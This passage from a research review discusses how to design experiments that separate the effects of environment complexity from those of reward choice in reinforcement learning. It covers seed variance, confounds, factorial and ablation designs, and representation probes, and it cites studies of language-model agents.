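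*What Broke & Why* (2026) makes a similar calculation for language models. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99. *CRAX* (2026), a set of tests for safe reinforcement learning, finds little benefit from using more than five seeds on most of its tasks, but warns that the number depends on the algorithm and that using only a few seeds can understate the variance.

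The variance also has several sources. *Memory or a Clock?* distinguishes real differences between seeds, maps that are hard for every agent, maps that suit particular seeds, and chance in the test itself. More test episodes reduce only the last of these, so testing each agent a thousand times doesn't make up for having trained only three.

### Confounds and controls

Even a fully crossed experiment can credit the wrong cause if the cells differ in something besides the world and the reward.

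| Confound | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | One world may suit the learner's current ability better | Match the worlds by how often the starting agent succeeds, and include a world that is hard but not rich |
| Reward density | One reward may arrive more often than another | Add intermediate rewards of the kind that keeps the best policy the same |
| States visited | A reward may help only by leading the agent to more instructive places | Replay one agent's experience to another agent with a different reward |
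| Curriculum | One world may present its problems in a more helpful order | Fix the order, or use the same rule for choosing it, in every cell |
| Pretraining | The agent may already have the ability | Use the same starting model in every cell, then repeat with a different model or random weights |
| Rewards tied to one world | A reward for shells can't teach anything in a world without shells | Put every rewarded object in every world |

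Difficulty and curriculum are hard to separate, because a mixture that includes easy problems can teach an agent to solve hard ones. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a language model that initially could not find its way through the largest branching networks learned to do so when training included smaller ones in equal proportion. If only one world in a factorial experiment contained easy problems, its agents might do better on the test battery for that reason alone.

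Reward density depends on the environment as well as the reward function. An agent that earns a point per pebble is rewarded more often on a stony beach than on a sandy one. An experimenter can measure how long the untrained agent takes to earn its first reward in each cell and add intermediate rewards where it takes too long. These must be the potential-based rewards described earlier, because others could change which behavior is optimal.

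To illustrate the replay control, suppose pebble collectors score 50 on the battery and wheat farmers in the same world score 70. The researcher records everything the farmers saw and did, then replaces their rewards with those a pebble collector would have received. A new agent learns from this record. If it scores close to 70, the wheat reward helped mainly by leading the farmers to useful experience. If it scores close to 50, the reward also mattered for what the agent learned from the same experience. Because an agent learning from a record can't try anything new, the comparison also needs an agent that learns from the same record with the original wheat rewards.

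Suitable recordings already exist. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) tests its method on 16 tasks using a benchmark called ExORL, in which agents learn from a fixed record of wide exploration that contains no task rewards.

However, one batch of recorded experience isn't enough. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents in three settings, on three independent batches of experience with eight seeds each. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, less than the batch or unexplained differences between runs. In the hardest setting, taking several samples from a single batch instead of collecting new batches halved the measured standard deviation, from 0.36 to 0.18. It also missed the worst failures, which occurred in three of ten runs with new batches but in none of the 24 runs with samples from one batch.

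An experiment can vary the reward without changing the environment by including several kinds of object and changing only which kind earns points. *RAIL* (2026) does this with a task in which an agent collects medical kits. The modified version adds an equal number of rubber ducks, also placed at random, and changes which object is rewarded. The agent earns 1 point for each correct object, loses 1 for a wrong object or for hitting a wall, and earns 10 for completing the set. Both tasks therefore have the same surroundings and almost the same reward function.

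*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) generates training problems as pairs of a task and a level. Pairing is a sensible way to avoid impossible combinations, such as a task about doors in a level without any. But an experimenter who trains agents on each reward only in the worlds that suit it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the environment.

### Experiments that come close

The simulation of seasons by Heesom-Green and colleagues is already a small factorial experiment that combined each number of seasons tested with both rewards. But its main outcome was network size, which one of the rewards penalised directly. It had no battery of transfer tests, so it can't show which combination produced the most capable agents.

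*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) varied the environment and the reward signal separately in language-model agents. The environment experiments used TextWorld, a text adventure in which an agent walks through rooms and handles objects. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in a basic world with two rooms and three objects, and in larger versions. The table shows each model's success rate in its training world before and after training, then the trained model's success rate in the largest world, which had eight rooms and twelve objects.

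| Training world | Success before training | Success after training | Success in the largest world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 17% | 88% | 27% |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 7% | 68% | 51% |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 8% | 54% | 27% |
| 8 rooms, 12 objects | 3% | 51% | 51% |

Training with more rooms prepared the model for the largest world as well as training in that world did, while training with more objects helped no more than training in the basic world, even though the added objects were harder for the model than the added rooms. The difference therefore doesn't come simply from difficulty, or from longer solutions, since the shortest solution to every quest was four steps. It suggests that the model learned a skill from exploring many rooms that it didn't learn from handling many objects.

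The differences are large, but the exact figures are uncertain. Wang and Ammanabrolu report a success rate of 88% for the basic world with a 12-step limit in one comparison and 80% in another.

To test the effect of the reward, they trained a larger model on a separate set of TextWorld tasks, giving it either a point only at the end or additional points along the way. They also used two learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO. Before training, the model solved 29% of the tasks.

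| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The method of the worked example attributes about 51% of the variance in these six numbers to the reward, 7% to the algorithm and 42% to their interaction. The middle reward brought no improvement with PPO but a 26-point gain with RLOO. Because there is only one figure per cell, the interaction share includes chance differences between runs, so the true interaction may be smaller. Still, if an experimenter used only one of these algorithms, their conclusion about whether the middle reward helps could depend on which one they chose.

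Wang and Ammanabrolu found an even larger effect of the reward when agents had to fix real software. A model that solved 4% of the problems before training solved 4.2% after training with a reward only for passing all the tests, and 22% after training with credit for each test passed. A perfect repair earns the maximum under both rewards, so the credit for each test mainly made learning easier, as the points along the way did for the robot at the twenty junctions.

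A crossed version would train a model under each of the three rewards in each of the four worlds, for twelve combinations in total. It could also test whether an agent learns more from easy tasks in a complicated world than from hard tasks in a plain one, as *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) varies the reward and the random seed, rather than the reward and the environment. A language model wrote five reward functions for the same task, and an agent trained on each with five seeds. In a grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door, the choice of reward function accounted for 96% of the variance (confidence interval 66% to 100%). This is strong evidence that the reward can decide whether an agent learns a given task. But all 25 runs used the same environment, so the experiment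 could not measure the environment's effect.

In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents train in one simulated world while a program adjusts the added rewards. The program looks for rewards that produce agents able to cope when two physical properties of the world are between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. The agents never train in these altered worlds, but the rewards carry information about them, so a good result would not be evidence that the reward matters independently of the environment.

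The software for a larger experiment is becoming cheap. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) treats an environment's dynamics, observations and rewards as parts that can vary, and uses programs that write code to build new environments for about $4 each. Half of its 36 environments reward success at the end, and half let the agent collect points over time. Comparing the two halves wouldn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the environments also differ in other ways. An experiment could address this by giving every environment both kinds of reward, which would produce 72 combinations of environment and reward.

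Such an experiment would need to change one of AutoEnv's quality checks, which discards an environment if a weaker language model consistently earns more reward in it than a stronger one. This check removes faulty games, but it could also remove combinations of environment and reward in which earning the reward takes little skill. Those are the cases that could count against the view that complex environments drive intelligence.

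Testing every combination becomes impractical when there are many factors. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, show how to choose a balanced sample. They varied five parts of the software that connects a language model to its task, such as the tools and the form of the observations, with three versions of each. They trained on 18 of the 243 possible combinations, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared together exactly twice, and tested on 18 combinations that the model had not seen. A small model trained this way with GRPO scored 9.8 points higher, averaged over three benchmarks, than one trained on a single combination.

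This experiment kept the tasks and their scoring the same, so it doesn't test the reward. Studying how worlds and rewards interact would also require training on more combinations, because in a sample this small, an apparent effect of one part can come from an interaction between two others.

### Drawing the reward at random

A factorial experiment with two or three rewards provides little evidence for or against the claim that intelligence emerges under *most* rewards. Researchers could test this claim by drawing, say, 100 rewards from a stated distribution, training an agent on each one in a complex environment and a simple one, and counting how often a chosen ability appears. They should also reward the ability directly in some runs, to check that the learner can acquire it at all.

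The environment view predicts that an ability such as navigation will appear under most rewards in the rich world and under few in the poor one. If the ability appeared under only a small minority of rewards in the rich world, even though agents learned it when rewarded for it directly, that would refute the environment view for this distribution of rewards. The reward view predicts that the ability will appear only under rewards that suit it, so its appearance under nearly every sampled reward would be strong evidence against that view. If 75 of 100 sampled rewards produced the ability, the true proportion across the distribution would probably lie between about 67% and 83%.

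The distribution matters as much here as it did for the pebble rewards with different limits. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018), researchers described a simulated body's state as a list of numbers $s$, drew a random direction $v$, and gave the agent a reward of

$$R = v^{\mathsf T} s$$

at each step. Each agent had 64 such rewards to learn. A simulated cheetah learned little more than running forwards at one speed and backwards at another, a swimmer hardly moved, and a four-legged body behaved too inconsistently to show any particular skill. Training on one random reward at a time gave no better results. The paper concludes that rewards of this form don't produce interesting behaviour in these environments, but that random rewards of another form might.

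This is only weak evidence against robustness over all rewards, because the environments were simple simulations of movement and the rewards were random mixtures of joint angles and speeds, unlike any goal a person would choose.

### Swapping the reward

If different rewards require similar abilities, an agent trained on one reward should quickly learn another in the same world. Suppose a new agent takes 10 million steps to learn to farm wheat competently, while an agent first trained to collect pebbles takes 2 million, or 80% fewer. The experimenter would repeat this comparison for many pairs of rewards and include agents whose first reward was constant, because experience in the world might help by itself.

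Under the environment view, agents trained on one reward in a rich world should learn a second much faster than new agents do, for most pairs of rewards. Under the reward view, earlier training should help only when the two rewards are similar. If pebble collectors learned to farm no faster than new agents, or more slowly, the idea of shared sub-goals would fail for that pair. If they learned as fast as agents that had previously farmed for a slightly different wheat reward, the similarity between the rewards would seem unimportant.

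*Remember to be Curious* (2026) reports one case in which training on a different reward first improved performance on the final task. An agent explored three-dimensional spaces with curiosity as its only reward, then trained for a few episodes on a reward for picking apples. It did better at picking apples than an agent trained on the apple reward from the beginning for the same total number of episodes. But researchers designed the curiosity reward to encourage exploration, so this result doesn't show whether an agent first rewarded for collecting pebbles would have the same advantage.

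*Zero-shot* reinforcement learning takes the swap further. As *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the agent first gathers knowledge of an environment that provides no reward, and must then follow a good policy for any new reward without more training. The new reward usually comes as a set of example states with their values, which the program condenses into a short list of numbers. Although the environment provides no reward in the first phase, the program simulates rewards for many randomly chosen lists, so the agent trains on a wide range of artificial goals. An experimenter would have to vary that range too before attributing the results to the environment alone.

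### Removing one feature

Another test is to remove a single feature of the world, keep the reward the same, and check which ability disappears. Removing the tides from the beach should eliminate the ability to predict them but leave the ability to grasp pebbles. The experimenter should write down these predictions in advance. If removing the tides did not affect tide prediction, the environment's demand would not explain that ability. If changing the reward left the ability in place but removing the tides eliminated it, the reward view would be wrong about that ability. The compass was such a feature in the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues, where inland foraging rarely evolved without it.

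Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, applied this method to exploration. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to choose among three slot machines with unknown odds, and to cross a grid with holes. The reward included no bonus for exploring. After each round, the odds or the grid changed with probability $1/n$, so the same situation lasted $n$ rounds on average. When $n$ is large, information from an early round remains useful later.

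In the table, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and one that already knows the best choice scores 1. Thompson sampling is a standard method that always explores when it is uncertain.

| Average rounds before a change | Trained agent, slot machines | Thompson sampling, slot machines | Trained agent, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
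| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

Rentschler and Roberts's scores alone don't establish their conclusion that exploration disappears when the situation doesn't recur. Thompson sampling explores by design, yet its score also fell, because exploring can't raise the score when everything changes after one round. A low score may therefore mean that the agent no longer explores or only that exploring no longer helps. To find out which, researchers could take an agent trained at $n = 1$ and test it at $n = 30$ without more training. The transfer battery serves the same purpose in the factorial design.

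They also changed the objective by training agents to ignore rewards from later rounds. With the slot machines, this made no appreciable difference. On the grid, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41, a much smaller drop than when the situation stopped recurring. Both changes are extreme in different ways, so the sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable, but the recurring situation seems to have mattered more for this ability than the objective did.

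The agent's memory was just as necessary. When it could take in only 32 pieces of recent history instead of 64, its score with the slot machines fell from 0.55 to −0.05. Removing a feature of the world therefore shows what that feature contributes to a particular learner, and the same removal might not affect a learner without enough memory.

### Comparing what agents represent

Agents can behave differently and still have learned the same things about their world. An agent rewarded for growing wheat and one rewarded for collecting pebbles may both keep track of where they are, although they walk to different places. To test this, researchers could show both agents the same observations, record the activity of their networks, and train a simple program to predict facts such as the agent's position or the state of the tide from that activity. They would repeat this with untrained networks,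 because some of these facts may be predictable from the activity of any network that receives the observations.

The environment view predicts that agents with different rewards in the same rich world will represent many of the same facts, and that agents with the same reward in different worlds will have less in common. The reward view predicts the reverse. If agents rewarded for collecting pebbles represented only pebbles, and agents rewarded for farming represented only wheat, then their shared sub-goals would have had no visible effect on what they know. If both groups represented nearly the same facts, their different rewards would have had little effect on what they know.

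*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes part of this comparison by measuring *causal emergence* in the networks of agents trained in six environments of increasing complexity, with several algorithms and network designs. Causal emergence is roughly how much information a whole system carries about its future beyond what its separate parts carry. In successful agents, causal emergence early in training predicted the final reward. Researchers could repeat these measurements with several rewards in each environment.

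A shared representation would still be weaker evidence than a shared ability, because the agent may not use it. Researchers could check whether it does with the kind of intervention described earlier, by altering what seems to encode the agent's position. If the farmer and the pebble collector both then went the wrong way when trying to reach their own goals, they would be using the same kind of knowledge for different rewards.
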